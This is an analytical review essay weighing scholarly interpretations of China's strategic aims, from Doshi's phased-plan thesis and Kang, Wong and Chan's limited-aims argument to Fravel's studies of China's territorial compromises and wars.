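Deng's advice after Tiananmen was *taoguang yanghui*, which means roughly to conceal one's light and cultivate oneself in obscurity. The usual English version, "hide capabilities and bide time", makes it sound like an ambush. Xiong Guangkai, a retired Chinese general, objected to this in 2010, saying the phrase only recommended keeping a low profile.

Doshi's reading doesn't depend on how the maxim is translated into English. In Brookings' *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness?*, he points out that Deng and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao all tied it to the "international balance of power" and expected to drop it when the balance changed. In 2009, a year after the financial crisis began, Hu told a conference of China's ambassadors that the country should "actively accomplish something". Deng's formula already paired keeping a low profile with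 "accomplishing something", and Hu stressed the second half. Doshi calls this a momentous decision, because Hu was adjusting Deng's fundamental guidance. The occasion also mattered, because leaders gave such speeches only every six or seven years. Outsiders have only the excerpts the Party chose to publish.

Hu's speech is good evidence that the change predates Xi, whom many Western commentators credit with it. In the speech, Hu also called for a network of roads, railways and pipelines linking China to its neighbors, four years before Xi announced the Belt and Road. The purpose of the change is less clear. Doshi himself lists the purposes of the low profile as avoiding conflict with the United States, reducing the risk of encirclement and making room for development. A government that wanted only these things would also have raised its profile once it was strong enough to do so safely. Mastro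 (2022) makes a related objection in *China's Grand Strategy*, a mostly admiring review. China's leaders said that their approach would change with the balance of power, but not that they would then build a Chinese order.

### From submarines to aircraft carriers

Doshi's clearest evidence for a phased plan comes from the Chinese navy. A large trading country with disputed islands far from its coast has obvious uses for an aircraft carrier, and Chinese admirals had wanted one for years. But China did not put a carrier into service until 2012. In the meantime it built the world's largest stock of naval mines, the world's largest submarine fleet and the first ballistic missile designed to hit ships.

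Before 1989 the navy was moving toward "sea control", the ability to hold distant waters. After the Gulf War, the Party and military texts Doshi cites turned to "sea denial", keeping American ships away from China. They recommended building "whatever the enemy fears" and catching up in some areas but not in others. A carrier would have been expensive, easy for the Americans to sink, and frightening to the neighbors. Doshi's institutional evidence is that the leadership kept to sea denial even though its admirals wanted big ships. China changed course after 2008. In 2009 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, reportedly approved refitting an unfinished Soviet carrier, and plans for a second and third followed.

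A phased plan explains China's naval purchases in the 1990s well, and the obvious rival explanations do not. If the navy's own wishes had driven the budget, China would have bought carriers sooner. If Beijing had mainly worried about its oil shipments, it would have bought escorts rather than mines. But a frightened government with no plan to displace the United States would also have bought mines and submarines.

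The switch to carriers is harder to attribute to the financial crisis. Hu was already warning in 2003 about the "Malacca dilemma", China's dependence on a narrow strait that others could close, and in 2004 he gave the armed forces missions far from home. According to a review in The Maritime Executive, the navy had decided on carriers in the late 1990s, when it sent a businessman to buy the unfinished ship from Ukraine on the pretext of turning it into a floating casino. Mastro adds that the number of Chinese destroyers rose between 2000 and 2010 while the number of submarines fell. Another possible explanation is that China wanted a full navy all along and acquired it in stages as its shipyards improved and its tax revenue grew.

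Doshi can reply that the hull lay in a Chinese port for years before the leadership approved the refit, and that something must explain the timing. The crisis may well explain it, by making Beijing less afraid of how Washington would react. But that would show only when China felt free to build carriers, not why it wanted them. Mastro cites a Chinese military scholar who thought they would be most useful against "trouble-making countries", which suggests they were meant for coercing weaker states, though protecting tankers requires some of the same ships.

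### Does hindsight make it look planned?

Other scholars divide the same years differently. Goldstein (2020), in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, also sees one goal since 1992, national rejuvenation, and three approaches to it, but he has them starting in 1992, in 1996 and under Xi. He attributes the changes to China's own capabilities, the international setting and foreign reactions to Chinese policy. Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, doubts that there was a sharp break after the financial crisis, because he found that much of China's diplomacy in 2010 fell within the range of the previous two decades. Alan Wachman, an American political scientist, warned in testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, that people "connecting the dots" were mistaking old attitudes for new ones. He argued that Beijing's means had changed.

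Several of the boundaries between Doshi's phases are blurry. China founded a forum with African governments in 2000, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Russia and Central Asian states in 2001, and a forum with Arab governments in 2004, all during the supposed blunting phase. Doshi answers that Beijing did not institutionalize these bodies as firmly as it later did its infrastructure bank. That is true, but it means the phases differ only in degree.

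David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, asked at the Brookings launch why the American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan had not changed Chinese strategy before 2008. Doshi had already answered a similar question from Michael O'Hanlon, who interviewed him before the panel. He said that a grand strategy, like a cargo ship, turns slowly, and that only a shock to Beijing's beliefs will change it. In his account, the Iraq war at first confirmed Beijing's belief that America was strong, and the financial crisis contradicted it. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because any event that fails to change the strategy can be called too minor a shock.

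A related worry is how analysts select their evidence. Jude Blanchette told the same audience that he usually had about fifty Party documents open on his screen, and that another analyst could choose texts promising cooperation and tell a much kinder story. *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, an article on the news site Pearls and Irritations, describes a 115-page policy study of influential China watchers, including Doshi, and reports its criticism that such experts "sometimes rely on a narrow subset of sources" and take them out of context.

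Jackie Deal, a defense analyst on the panel, defended Doshi. Doshi explains in an appendix how he ranks his sources, gives more weight to speeches for internal audiences, and in each chapter tests rival explanations such as lobbying by interest groups. He is far more careful than Pillsbury, whom he criticizes for relying on anecdote. Doshi does not claim that anyone wrote down a three-stage plan in 1989. He says that no master document exists and that each strategy was a response to events, so "plan" is too strong a word for what he has found. Mastro compares the process to the Party's old saying about crossing a river by feeling for the stones, which describes improvising the route to a goal already chosen.

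Bureaucratic and personal interests could explain part of the record. State construction firms wanted foreign contracts and the navy wanted ships. Mattis (2021), in *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy*, regrets that Doshi leaves out the Party's "vicious internal politics", but thinks that most of those fights were about who held power, not what to do with it. Blanchette gives individuals more weight. In 2006 and 2007 it was unclear whether Xi or Li Keqiang would get the top job, and he guesses that China would have been much less assertive under Li. He also doubts that any Chinese leadership can plan ten, twenty or thirty years ahead.

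### Reacting to Washington

Doshi's theory treats the perceived American threat as one of the two causes of Chinese strategy, so critics who blame American pressure partly agree with him. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts that Beijing has spent decades reducing its exposure to American power. He objects that Doshi never considers Beijing's perspective, given that American bases and allies ring China's coast and nothing comparable surrounds the United States. Doshi recommends that Washington stall Chinese-led institutions and discourage other countries from hosting Chinese bases. Paul replies that Beijing founded those institutions because it feared this kind of obstruction.

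Doshi's best answer comes from the 1990s, when Beijing called the United States its main adversary even though Washington was opening its markets to China and helping it join international bodies. When China was about to join the World Trade Organization, Jiang warned ministers and provincial leaders that Western forces hoped to use its membership to overthrow the Party. Doshi concludes that Washington may never have been able to reassure Beijing. If so, American pressure cannot be the whole cause. But the fear Jiang expressed was for the regime's survival, which gave Beijing a defensive reason to blunt American power.

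The turn after 2008 is harder to explain as defensive, because Beijing did more when it thought Washington was weaker. A government that only feared American power could have relaxed, but it could also have used the time to make itself safer before the United States recovered. E-International Relations' *Hu Jintao's Foreign Policy Legacy* describes the leadership of those years as both confident and insecure.

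Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist, combined the two motives a decade before Doshi. In his 2011 book *A Contest for Supremacy*, he argued that the Party wanted to replace the United States as the dominant power in East Asia and hoped to do so without fighting, by avoiding confrontation, building up its strength and advancing step by step. He thought any rising China would want a larger role, but that one-party rule strengthened this ambition, because leaders who fear subversion by a democracy have a special reason to want that democracy's forces out of the region. In his account, regime security and regional primacy have a common source, and the argument does not depend on a global phase.

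Doshi's case is weakest on the global phase. Paul thinks that Xi's promises of a central place in the world do not amount to wanting to be the only superpower. Mastro finds that Chinese military planning still centers on Asia and that Beijing prefers nonmilitary means elsewhere. She also reads much of its activity in distant regions as support for its aims in Asia. Writing in China Leadership Monitor, the American political scientist Minxin Pei describes the strategy that emerged around 2020 as preparation for a long "new cold war", in which China would reduce its vulnerabilities and mobilize its resources at home. Some of the evidence since then fits his account better than Doshi's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that Beijing's official view of the world became more negative in the five months between the Party's proposals for the current five-year plan and the plan itself,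 and it thought American actions were probably the main reason. In 2026 Doshi was still defending his broader reading of China's aims, in a letter answering Kang and colleagues.

### A rising power or a peaking one?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley expect trouble from China for nearly the opposite reason, which is that its rise is ending. In their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, they argue that the most dangerous power is one that has risen fast and sees its rise coming to an end. Years of growth have raised its ambitions and alarmed its neighbors. When growth slows and the neighbors unite against it, its leaders conclude that waiting will only make things worse, and they gamble while they are still strong. The book's main examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Brands and Beckley think China is reaching this point, with an aging population, heavy debts and rivals increasingly aligned against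 it, and that the risk of war is greatest in the 2020s.

Deal made a similar argument about timing in August 2021. She pointed to the limits of China's old growth model, to Beijing's bet on AI and other technologies as a way around them, and to three fields of missile silos that analysts had discovered that summer. She feared that Beijing would try to lock in its gains within the next two to six years. More than five years have passed without a sudden move of that kind.

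The historical cases only partly fit the theory. German leaders in 1914 were worried about Russia's growing strength, and Japan attacked after an American oil embargo, so pressure from rivals explains much of what Brands and Beckley attribute to decline. The Soviet economy also stagnated, but after invading Afghanistan Moscow eventually gave up its empire. Whether China is peaking is also unsettled, and Doshi has disputed it. He wrote an article titled "Underestimating China" with Kurt Campbell, another former Biden official, and in an interview with ChinaTalk he discussed how to judge China's debts, demography and slow growth without losing sight of its strengths.

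The theory depends on whether Chinese leaders think China is peaking. In public they say the opposite. In January 2021 Xi said that time and momentum were on China's side, and *Xi Projects Confidence in Shorter New Year's Speech* (Hope 2026) reports official claims that the country's economic, technological and military strength has reached a "new stage". Hope takes this as a sign that Beijing's approach to the world is changing again, and Doshi would read it the same way. Leaders who privately feared decline might make the same boast, but they would be more likely to take a large risk soon, whereas Beijing has mostly reacted to Washington's moves since 2021.

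### Global from the start?

Peter Mattis thinks Doshi dates the Party's global ambition too late. In his review of *The Long Game*, he objected that Doshi treats the community of common destiny as mainly regional, although official texts had applied it to the whole world since at least 2011. He also pointed to 1993, when Chinese diplomats tried to weaken the idea of universal human rights ahead of a world conference in Vienna. In *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (Statecraft & Strategy, October 2026), he and Jonah Reisboard go further, arguing that the Party has always had global ambitions and that its objectives have no clear limit.

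Their history runs from Mao, who wanted China to be the largest steel producer in the world and not merely in Asia, to Hu, who put $6.5 billion into foreign propaganda in 2008. They also say that Mao competed with Stalin for the leadership of world communism. Most historians date that contest to after Stalin's death in 1953, but Mao undoubtedly wanted the role. These examples show that the Party has thought globally for a long time, but they are mostly about rank and influence, and a government can want to produce the most steel without wanting to write other countries' laws.

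Reisboard and Mattis are more original on regime security. They think it is too simple to say that the Party's highest priority is staying in power, because governing also requires a program and the leaders do not spend every day fighting for survival. Most protests in China are about things like unfinished homes and cruelty to animals, and the security services handle them routinely, which leaves the leadership time and money for rejuvenation. They treat the "White Paper" movement of November 2022 as an anomaly. In that movement, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread to 39 cities after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people. But the government dropped most of its pandemic controls within weeks, and after protests in 21 provinces, the leadership would have reason to keep planning for the next such movement.

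## What is the case that China's aims are limited?

*What Does China Want?*, by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan (*International Security*, summer 2025), is the fullest recent statement of the view that Beijing's aims are limited. Most participants in the argument over a phased plan work from speeches and documents they chose themselves. Kang, Wong and Chan tried to leave less to choice by using a computer to track particular phrases through the Party's publications.

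### Three phrases

The authors drew on about 12,000 articles and several hundred speeches. According to the introduction that Pekingnology reprinted, these came from *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and the speeches of Xi and other senior officials, and the analysis allowed for the fact that Chinese statements vary in authority. They studied three phrases. Analysts who worry about China often quote two of them, "struggle" and "rise of the East, decline of the West", as signs of hostile intent, and tend to dismiss the third, "no intention to replace the United States", as propaganda.

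"Struggle" (*douzheng*) is a favorite word of Mao's that sounds alarming in English. Kang and his co-authors found that it overwhelmingly refers to domestic troubles such as corruption and poverty, according to a reader's review on the site of Sinica, a podcast that interviewed them. They also found that the slogan about East and West (*dongsheng xijiang*) is rare. *What China Doesn’t Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, counts 32 *People's Daily* articles that contain it. Kang, Wong and Chan say that leaders use the slogan to describe a trend and to argue for a more capable state at home, and that when Xi uses it, he often adds that China does not intend to change the United States or replace it.

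They also examined the 176 speeches in which Xi referred to the United States between 2012 and 2024, and found that cooperation was the dominant theme. Even on Taiwan and the South China Sea, he spoke of defending China's borders rather than extending them. They then read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, in Chinese and in English translation, and found no mention of a wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

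Kang and his co-authors conclude that China is a status-quo power concerned with regime stability. They call its aims "unambiguous, enduring, and limited" and say these concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They accept that China bullies its neighbors but say it does not seek to conquer them. They therefore think the American military buildup in the Pacific wastes money and may provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

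An obvious objection is that governments rarely announce a plan to dominate others. The paper's best answer is that the United States does. American politicians of both parties speak openly of primacy and call their country indispensable, while Chinese speeches contain nothing comparable. But American leaders began to talk this way after their country had achieved primacy, and rising powers have usually described themselves differently. In 1940 Japan said its "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere" would free Asia from Western empires. A reader of Pekingnology who raised this example suspected that Chinese official language would look much the same whatever Beijing intended. One check would be to run the same searches on Japanese newspapers of the 1930s. If they also made Japan look inward and peaceable, the searches would be very weak evidence that China's aims are limited.

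### What a search can miss

Five scholars criticized the article in four letters in the journal's summer 2026 issue. In one, Andrea Ghiselli of the University of Exeter and Todd Hall of Oxford wrote that "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence". Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will miss those attacks.

This is a serious problem for the evidence from the 176 speeches. Xi often names the United States when he is addressing Americans or standing beside their president, which are occasions for talking about cooperation. When he complains, he generally leaves the name out. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, he warned that "external attempts to suppress and contain China" might escalate at any time, without saying whose. His remark in March 2023 that Western countries "led by the United States" were containing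 and encircling China made news around the world because he so seldom says it outright.

The count of 32 articles has a similar weakness. The leadership's usual public phrase for the shift in power is "great changes unseen in a century", but Xi used the blunter slogan at a closed meeting in 2023. The low count in *People's Daily* shows that the Party avoids the slogan in public, but leaders may still often think in those terms.

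In the *Foreign Affairs* version, Kang and colleagues misdescribe Xi's July 2021 speech on the Party's centenary. They argue that this was the moment for Beijing to declare any larger ambitions, yet Xi mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggressive actions overseas. The official text also has a passage on the community of common destiny, in which Xi promises to press on with the Belt and Road and to give the world new opportunities. He did not call for Chinese leadership, so the mistake does not undermine their larger point.

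Rush Doshi's letter questioned the method used by Kang and his co-authors. *We want to know what China wants*, in Pearls and Irritations, describes the critics' charge that their choice of evidence makes it easy to mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence. How much the absence matters depends on how likely evidence would be to turn up if the ambition existed. A plan to conquer Vietnam would probably leave some trace in what the Party tells its citizens, because a government has to prepare people for a war. The Party does prepare them over Taiwan, whose return it teaches as a national duty. Its silence about other targets is therefore some evidence against plans for wars of conquest. It is much weaker evidence against an ambition for primacy, since making neighbors defer to Beijing requires no popular mobilization.

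Gruffydd-Jones welcomed the article as a "much-needed challenge" but thought that its data could not answer its question. He quoted the admission by Kang and his co-authors that "it is impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric". They had added that the words at least show what the Party wants its people to believe, but he replied that this is still different from what its leaders believe. Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University wrote the fourth letter, and Kang and his co-authors published a reply in the same issue.

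### Have the aims stayed the same?

The claim that China's aims are enduring is easier to check than the claim that its leaders are sincere. Theories of rising powers generally predict that a state will want more as it grows stronger. Kang and his co-authors answer that China inherited nearly all its main concerns, and they call the identity behind them "trans-dynastic". In 1895 Li Hongzhang, negotiating for the Qing dynasty after it lost a war to Japan, told the Japanese that Taiwan was a Chinese province that China could not cede. The Nationalist government that ruled China during the Second World War also wanted the island back, and Mao said in 1958 that the Party would never compromise on it. China was weak for most of that time, so its desire for Taiwan cannot come from its recent strength.

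The Party has not always claimed Taiwan. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Party would help Koreans in their struggle for independence, and that the same applied to Taiwan. The Party took up the claim to the island during the Second World War, more than eighty years ago and well before China had any prospect of enforcing it. This history weakens the description of China's aims as "trans-dynastic" more than it weakens the argument that those aims did not expand as China grew more powerful.

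Denny Roy, of the East-West Center in Honolulu, made a better objection in Asia Times. He thinks the claims China has added recently are small because its old ones were already vast. In his view, China inherited a long list of grievances as a fallen great power and did not need to lengthen it when it recovered, but it became more able to act on them. Ghiselli makes a related point in his letter, an extract of which the Italian research institute T.wai published. He thinks many of China's neighbors are no longer as relaxed as the article assumes.

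Kang and his co-authors say that East Asian states show no particular fear of China. *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, their January 2026 restatement in Pearls and Irritations, adds that Taiwan is a special case rather than the first of several targets. The neighbors' behavior only partly supports this view. Chinese soldiers marched in two Vietnamese military parades in 2025, which is hard to imagine if Hanoi expected an invasion. But Japan decided in 2022 to raise its security spending to 2 percent of national output, about double the old level, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. Both countries have maritime disputes with Beijing and treaties with Washington, so their alarm may reflect those disputes more than a general fear of Chinese domination.

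### How a search for safety spreads

Limited aims do not necessarily lead to limited conduct, which is the subject of Chan's June 2026 essay. In her view, Beijing's aims are the same, but it has changed its methods because Washington has changed its policy.

Technology is her first example. A 2015 government plan, *Made in China 2025*, already treated dependence on foreign suppliers as a weakness. American controls on exports of advanced chips then confirmed the fear, and Beijing put more effort into domestic chips, artificial intelligence and advanced manufacturing. China's leaders regard this as insurance, but Washington sees a bid to dominate the industries of the future and so has reason to tighten the controls again.

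Trade follows the same pattern. Exports make up roughly a fifth of China's output, and it imports more crude oil and coal than any other country. When American and European officials began talking about "de-risking", or reducing their dependence on Chinese supplies, Beijing began what Chan calls reverse de-risking. It has built routes that bypass narrow passages such as the Strait of Malacca and the Suez Canal, and it tries to rely more on demand at home. American arms sales to Taiwan lead China to fly more air patrols, which are then used to justify more arms sales. Chan calls the power shaped by these reactions a "defensive aggressor".

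Beijing's rare-earth rules of October 2025 fit her account well, because they responded to American pressure and Beijing suspended them when that pressure eased. Washington had just extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing then announced that foreign firms anywhere would need its permission to export certain goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, each side suspended its measure for a year. But the Chinese rule would also have given Chinese officials a say over factories in countries that had no part in the dispute.

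Australia is another useful case because China ended its coercion there. In 2020 Beijing blocked or taxed Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of the pandemic, and the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of fourteen grievances. Beijing lifted the remaining barriers between 2023 and the end of 2024. A friendlier government had taken office in Canberra, but it had kept its agreement to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. If Beijing had been determined to control Australian defense policy, it would probably have demanded more before lifting the barriers.

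Chan also describes a "wedge strategy" that fits her thesis less well, in which Beijing presents itself as the predictable power to separate Washington from its partners in Europe and Southeast Asia. Doshi would call this blunting. He and Chan can therefore agree about what Beijing is doing now but disagree about what it would do once the alliances had weakened.

Roy thinks the distinction between domestic and foreign aims offers little reassurance. In his account, Mao sent troops into Korea in 1950, about a year after the Party came to power, largely because he feared that the new regime would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. China was very poor then, but it still fought the world's strongest army. Roy also thinks China has built on disputed land in Bhutan partly to punish it for taking in Tibetan refugees. For most of the region, he argues, the danger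 is "Finlandization," in which countries would keep their own governments but avoid any policy that their large neighbor disliked, as Finland did during the Cold War.

### Which order does Beijing oppose?

Much of the alarm about China concerns "the international order", but Alastair Iain Johnston doubts that there is only one. In his 2019 *International Security* article, *China in a World of Orders*, he distinguishes at least eight, each with its own rules, in areas such as sovereignty, the use of force, trade, finance, the environment, information and political development. China accepts some of these orders, rejects some, and tolerates others. For example, it strongly supports the rules on sovereignty but opposes the idea that every country should move toward liberal democracy. Johnston concludes that it makes little sense to describe China as a revisionist power challenging a single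 American-led order.

American conduct since then has strengthened his case on trade. Washington has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, so the court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. It has also raised tariffs far above its old commitments. In September 2025 China said it would stop asking, in new WTO negotiations, for the special treatment given to developing countries. The concession was small, but Beijing had defended the privilege for years.

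Johnston's approach wrongly treats support for an order as support for its principles. Beijing may back the sovereignty rules because they protect the Party, and its abstention over Ukraine shows that it will set them aside for a useful partner. The orders that Beijing rejects are also the ones that matter most to people who fear Chinese power, because they concern elections and free speech.

Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing wants a world safe for autocracy rather than a world of autocracies. If she is right, Beijing should work with any government that leaves the Party alone. Elections removed leaders close to Beijing in Sri Lanka in 2015, the Maldives in 2018 and Zambia in 2021, and Beijing kept dealing with the winners. In the Maldives, voters chose a friendlier president only five years later. A government that cared about spreading its own system would have had reason to discourage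 such elections, and there is no good evidence that Beijing did.

Weiss has since developed the argument with Eun A Jo. *The Ideology Trap* (Jo and Weiss, 2026) separates whether a state thinks its ideology is valid for everyone from how widely it promotes that ideology abroad, two questions that people often confuse. A state can be universalist or particularist in its beliefs, and expansive or selective in promoting them. Jo and Weiss compare the Soviet Union under Stalin and Brezhnev with China under Deng and Xi, and find that today's China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways.

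Jo and Weiss also argue that a state can change its strategy without changing its underlying beliefs, so Beijing's present restraint offers only limited reassurance. Xi's insistence on "Chinese characteristics" seems to treat China's system as particular to China, and his party schools for friendly foreign politicians seem selective. But he or a successor could run many more such schools without revising any doctrine.

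### Dominance in Asia or first place everywhere

Other scholars accept that China does not want to replace the United States as global leader but still think its aims are large. In a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Mastro argued that Chinese leaders were telling the truth when they said they did not want Washington's position. In her view, they had no interest in a web of global alliances, in sending troops thousands of miles from home, or in leading institutions that would constrain China. But they wanted complete dominance in the Indo-Pacific and meant to force the United States out. Elsewhere, they wanted enough power to counter Washington when they needed to.

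She quoted a Chinese official who told her that "Being a great power means you get to do what you want" and that nobody can say anything about it. The remark is ambiguous, because a country can want to be free of others' objections without wanting to give them orders, though the effect on a small neighbor might be much the same.

Xi's speech at a security conference in Shanghai in May 2014 is better evidence for her view. He said that "it is for the people of Asia to run the affairs of Asia". He did not name the United States, so this is the kind of statement that Ghiselli and Hall think a word search would miss. It is also an authoritative statement of a regional aim, which is hard to reconcile with Kang's account. Kang could answer that Beijing has also said the opposite. In the joint statement of January 2011, it welcomed the United States as an Asia-Pacific nation that contributes to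 peace in the region. But Beijing negotiated that text with the Americans, whereas Xi was speaking to a mainly Asian audience.

Mastro argues in her 2024 book *Upstart* that China has copied American methods where that worked and avoided them where copying would have been inefficient or would have alarmed Washington. If so, China's lack of distant alliances may reflect a judgment about the best route to power, which Beijing could revise, rather than limited aims.

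Friedman's conclusion about geography is nearly the opposite of hers. He thinks Beijing seeks preeminence worldwide, but not regional or global hegemony. China is a leading trading partner for much of the world, and he says it uses that position to bend rules and alliances in its favor, in Asia and beyond. He advises Washington to compete through economic and cultural strengths and cooperation with other countries, because confrontation would do little against a rival that works mainly through trade.

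The idea that China seeks preeminence fits much of the record. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Beijing condemned the attacks but gave its partner no military help, as one would expect of a government that wants influence without the duties of a protector. But the idea is hard to disprove, because Beijing's assertiveness can be read as seeking priority and its restraint as avoiding the burdens.

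### What would count against each view?

Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, who wrote the essay in Pearls and Irritations on the letters, complains that people who fear China can interpret almost anything as confirmation of their fears. He says they take Chinese anger at American deployments as a sign of ambition, and Chinese fear of containment as a sign that China has ambitions to contain. He asks what evidence would persuade them otherwise. Scholars who think China's aims are limited face the same question. Few answer it directly, but their arguments imply the tests below.

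| View | What would count against it | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: a status-quo power | Large new territorial claims, or force used where no long-standing claim is at stake | Small new claims in Bhutan, according to Roy; tougher enforcement of old ones |
| Chan: a defensive aggressor | Coercion that continues after the pressure behind it has eased | Beijing shelved the rare-earth rules and lifted the Australian barriers |
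| Weiss: a world safe for autocracy | Beijing undermining a friendly democracy, or making aid depend on one-party rule | No good evidence of either |
| Johnston: many orders | Beijing turning against rules it now supports once it can write its own | Mixed: firm on trade rules, flexible on sovereignty over Ukraine |
| Mastro: dominance in Asia only | Alliances and large combat forces far from Asia, or contentment with American forces close to China | Neither |
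| Friedman: preeminence | Beijing defending distant partners, or settling for Asia | Neither |

Some of these views have been tested more rigorously than others. Weiss's and Chan's have held up in cases where Beijing could easily have acted differently. Mastro's prediction about distant forces has not been tested in this way, because China cannot yet sustain a large war far from home. Kang's view has been only partly tested. China is strong enough to seize a reef from the Philippines, but American treaties protect the larger targets, so its restraint toward them may be due only to deterrence.

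An American withdrawal from Asia would test these views better than another decade of speeches. If Kang is right, Beijing would press the claims it already makes against Japan and the Philippines and ask for little else. If Mastro is right, Beijing would also expect a say in which weapons those countries buy and which foreign ships may use their ports.

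## What does China's conduct in territorial disputes show?

Most countries that border China by land have never had an American treaty to protect them, so China's treatment of them is better evidence of its aims than its restraint toward Japan, which has one. In a 2005 article in *International Security*, Fravel examined all 23 disputes since 1949 between China and other governments over land or islands.

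Sixteen of the disputes lay along China's land frontier, four concerned offshore islands, and three concerned what Fravel calls the homeland, meaning Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of the 23, including all 16 on the frontier. The other was over White Dragon Tail, a small island that Mao handed to North Vietnam in 1957. In these compromises, China usually accepted less than half of the contested land. Its offers settled all of these disputes except those with India and Bhutan. The disputes over Hong Kong and Macao were also settled, for a total of 17 settlements, but in those two Britain and Portugal made the concessions.

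### Land in exchange for help

A government with a territorial dispute can fight, concede or wait. Waiting is usually safest, since war is risky and a leader who gives up land may lose his position. But an unresolved dispute harms relations with the neighbor. That matters a great deal when rebels are active near the border, because the neighbor can shelter them, arm them or send them back.

More than half of China is borderland where Tibetans, Uighurs, Mongols and other minorities live, and the Party had little hold on it in 1949. Fravel argues that unrest there, or a crisis of the Party's authority at home, made it so damaging to leave territorial disputes unsettled that the leaders preferred to trade land for their neighbors' help. This contradicts the familiar idea that embattled rulers start wars to distract their people.

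His best evidence is the timing of Beijing's compromises, which came during or after crises at home. Beijing declined Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, Mongolia's in 1957 and 1960, and Pakistan's in 1959 and 1961. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, it sought settlements with Nepal, Burma and India. Army regulations issued to officers in May 1960 stated that calming the southwest required stability outside the border as well as inside it. In 1962, with the country recovering from famine and tens of thousands of Kazakhs fleeing Xinjiang for the Soviet Union, Beijing opened talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan, and later with Afghanistan and the Soviet Union. After the Tiananmen crisis of 1989, it compromised with the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam.

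Another explanation is that China compromised to win support against Moscow. Fravel answers that the first offers came before the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960, and that Beijing was also bargaining with Moscow. This answer is more convincing for 1960 than for 1962, when relations with Moscow were already poor. He also concedes that no unrest preceded three of the compromises, including a 2004 deal with Russia over two river islands.

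### Tajikistan

The largest claim China has dropped was against Tajikistan, its poor western neighbor. The two governments disputed 28,430 square kilometers, about the size of Belgium, nearly all of it in the Pamir mountains. China had pressed the Pamir claim since the late nineteenth century. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Tajikistan fell into civil war and could hardly have resisted Chinese pressure.

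Beijing had a more urgent problem in Xinjiang, where bombings, assassinations and demonstrations were increasing. Border talks with Tajikistan resumed in 1997 as its civil war ended. A 1999 agreement divided one sector evenly, and in 2002 China accepted about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometers it had claimed in the Pamirs. Central Asian governments promised to deny separatists a base, and the regional border talks grew into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

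The percentage makes China look somewhat more generous than it was. Tajikistan already held the Pamirs, so China gave up a claim while Tajikistan gave up land. The Russian news agency Interfax reported the deal as a Tajik transfer of territory. An exaggerated opening claim makes almost any settlement look generous. Exaggerated claims don't explain every case, though, since China handed Pakistan 1,942 square kilometers under their 1960s agreement. And a government determined to expand would have asked a neighbor in Tajikistan's condition for much more than 1,000 square kilometers.

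China's neighbors also made concessions that did not involve land. Kazakhstan, which settled its border with China in the same decade, sent back suspected separatists, dissolved political parties and closed newspapers. The Party's concern for its own security made it willing to compromise on land, but also led it to interfere in its neighbors' politics. Fravel notes that the source of such peaceful behavior "is not necessarily benign".

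If Beijing compromised because it needed help, it should compromise less as that need shrinks. Fravel wrote in 2005 that China's firmer control of its borderlands would weaken its reasons to settle with India and Bhutan. When protests spread across Tibetan areas in March 2008, Beijing sent in troops and made no known new offer to either country.

### When China fought

In a companion article, *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) found that China had used force in six of the 23 disputes and seized little land it did not already control. He argues that the timing depended on bargaining power, meaning how much of the contested land a state holds and how well its forces can reach the rest. China tended to fight when a capable opponent was improving its position, and when China held little or none of what it claimed.

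China's dispute with India fits this account. In April 1960 Zhou Enlai offered the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a swap. China would recognize India's position in the east if India accepted China's hold on Aksai Chin, a high plateau in the west. That would have left China with 26 percent of the 125,000 square kilometers in dispute. The talks failed, and India began setting up posts in contested areas. In October 1962 Chinese troops overran Indian positions in both sectors. A month later Beijing declared a ceasefire and withdrew in the east, but it kept Aksai Chin.

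Fravel thinks Beijing attacked India in 1962 to force it to negotiate. China faced the same insecurity at home when it gave up land that year to Mongolia and North Korea, which were willing to bargain, whereas India had refused Beijing's terms.

The Soviet case looks even less like a land grab. In 1964 China and the Soviet Union reached a draft agreement that gave China 52 percent of the islands in their border rivers. The deal collapsed, Moscow reinforced the border, and in March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on one of the islands. The fighting raised the danger of nuclear war. In 1991 the two countries settled on almost the same terms as in 1964.

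China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam is the hardest of its land wars to describe as defensive. Its main purpose was to punish Hanoi for allying with Moscow and overthrowing Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government, which Beijing backed. Chinese troops captured several towns and left within a month, and in 1999 the two countries split the 227 square kilometers in dispute evenly. Beijing invaded a neighbor largely because of that neighbor's alliances and its conduct toward a third country. That suggests an interest in regional primacy that can't be measured by the land China kept.

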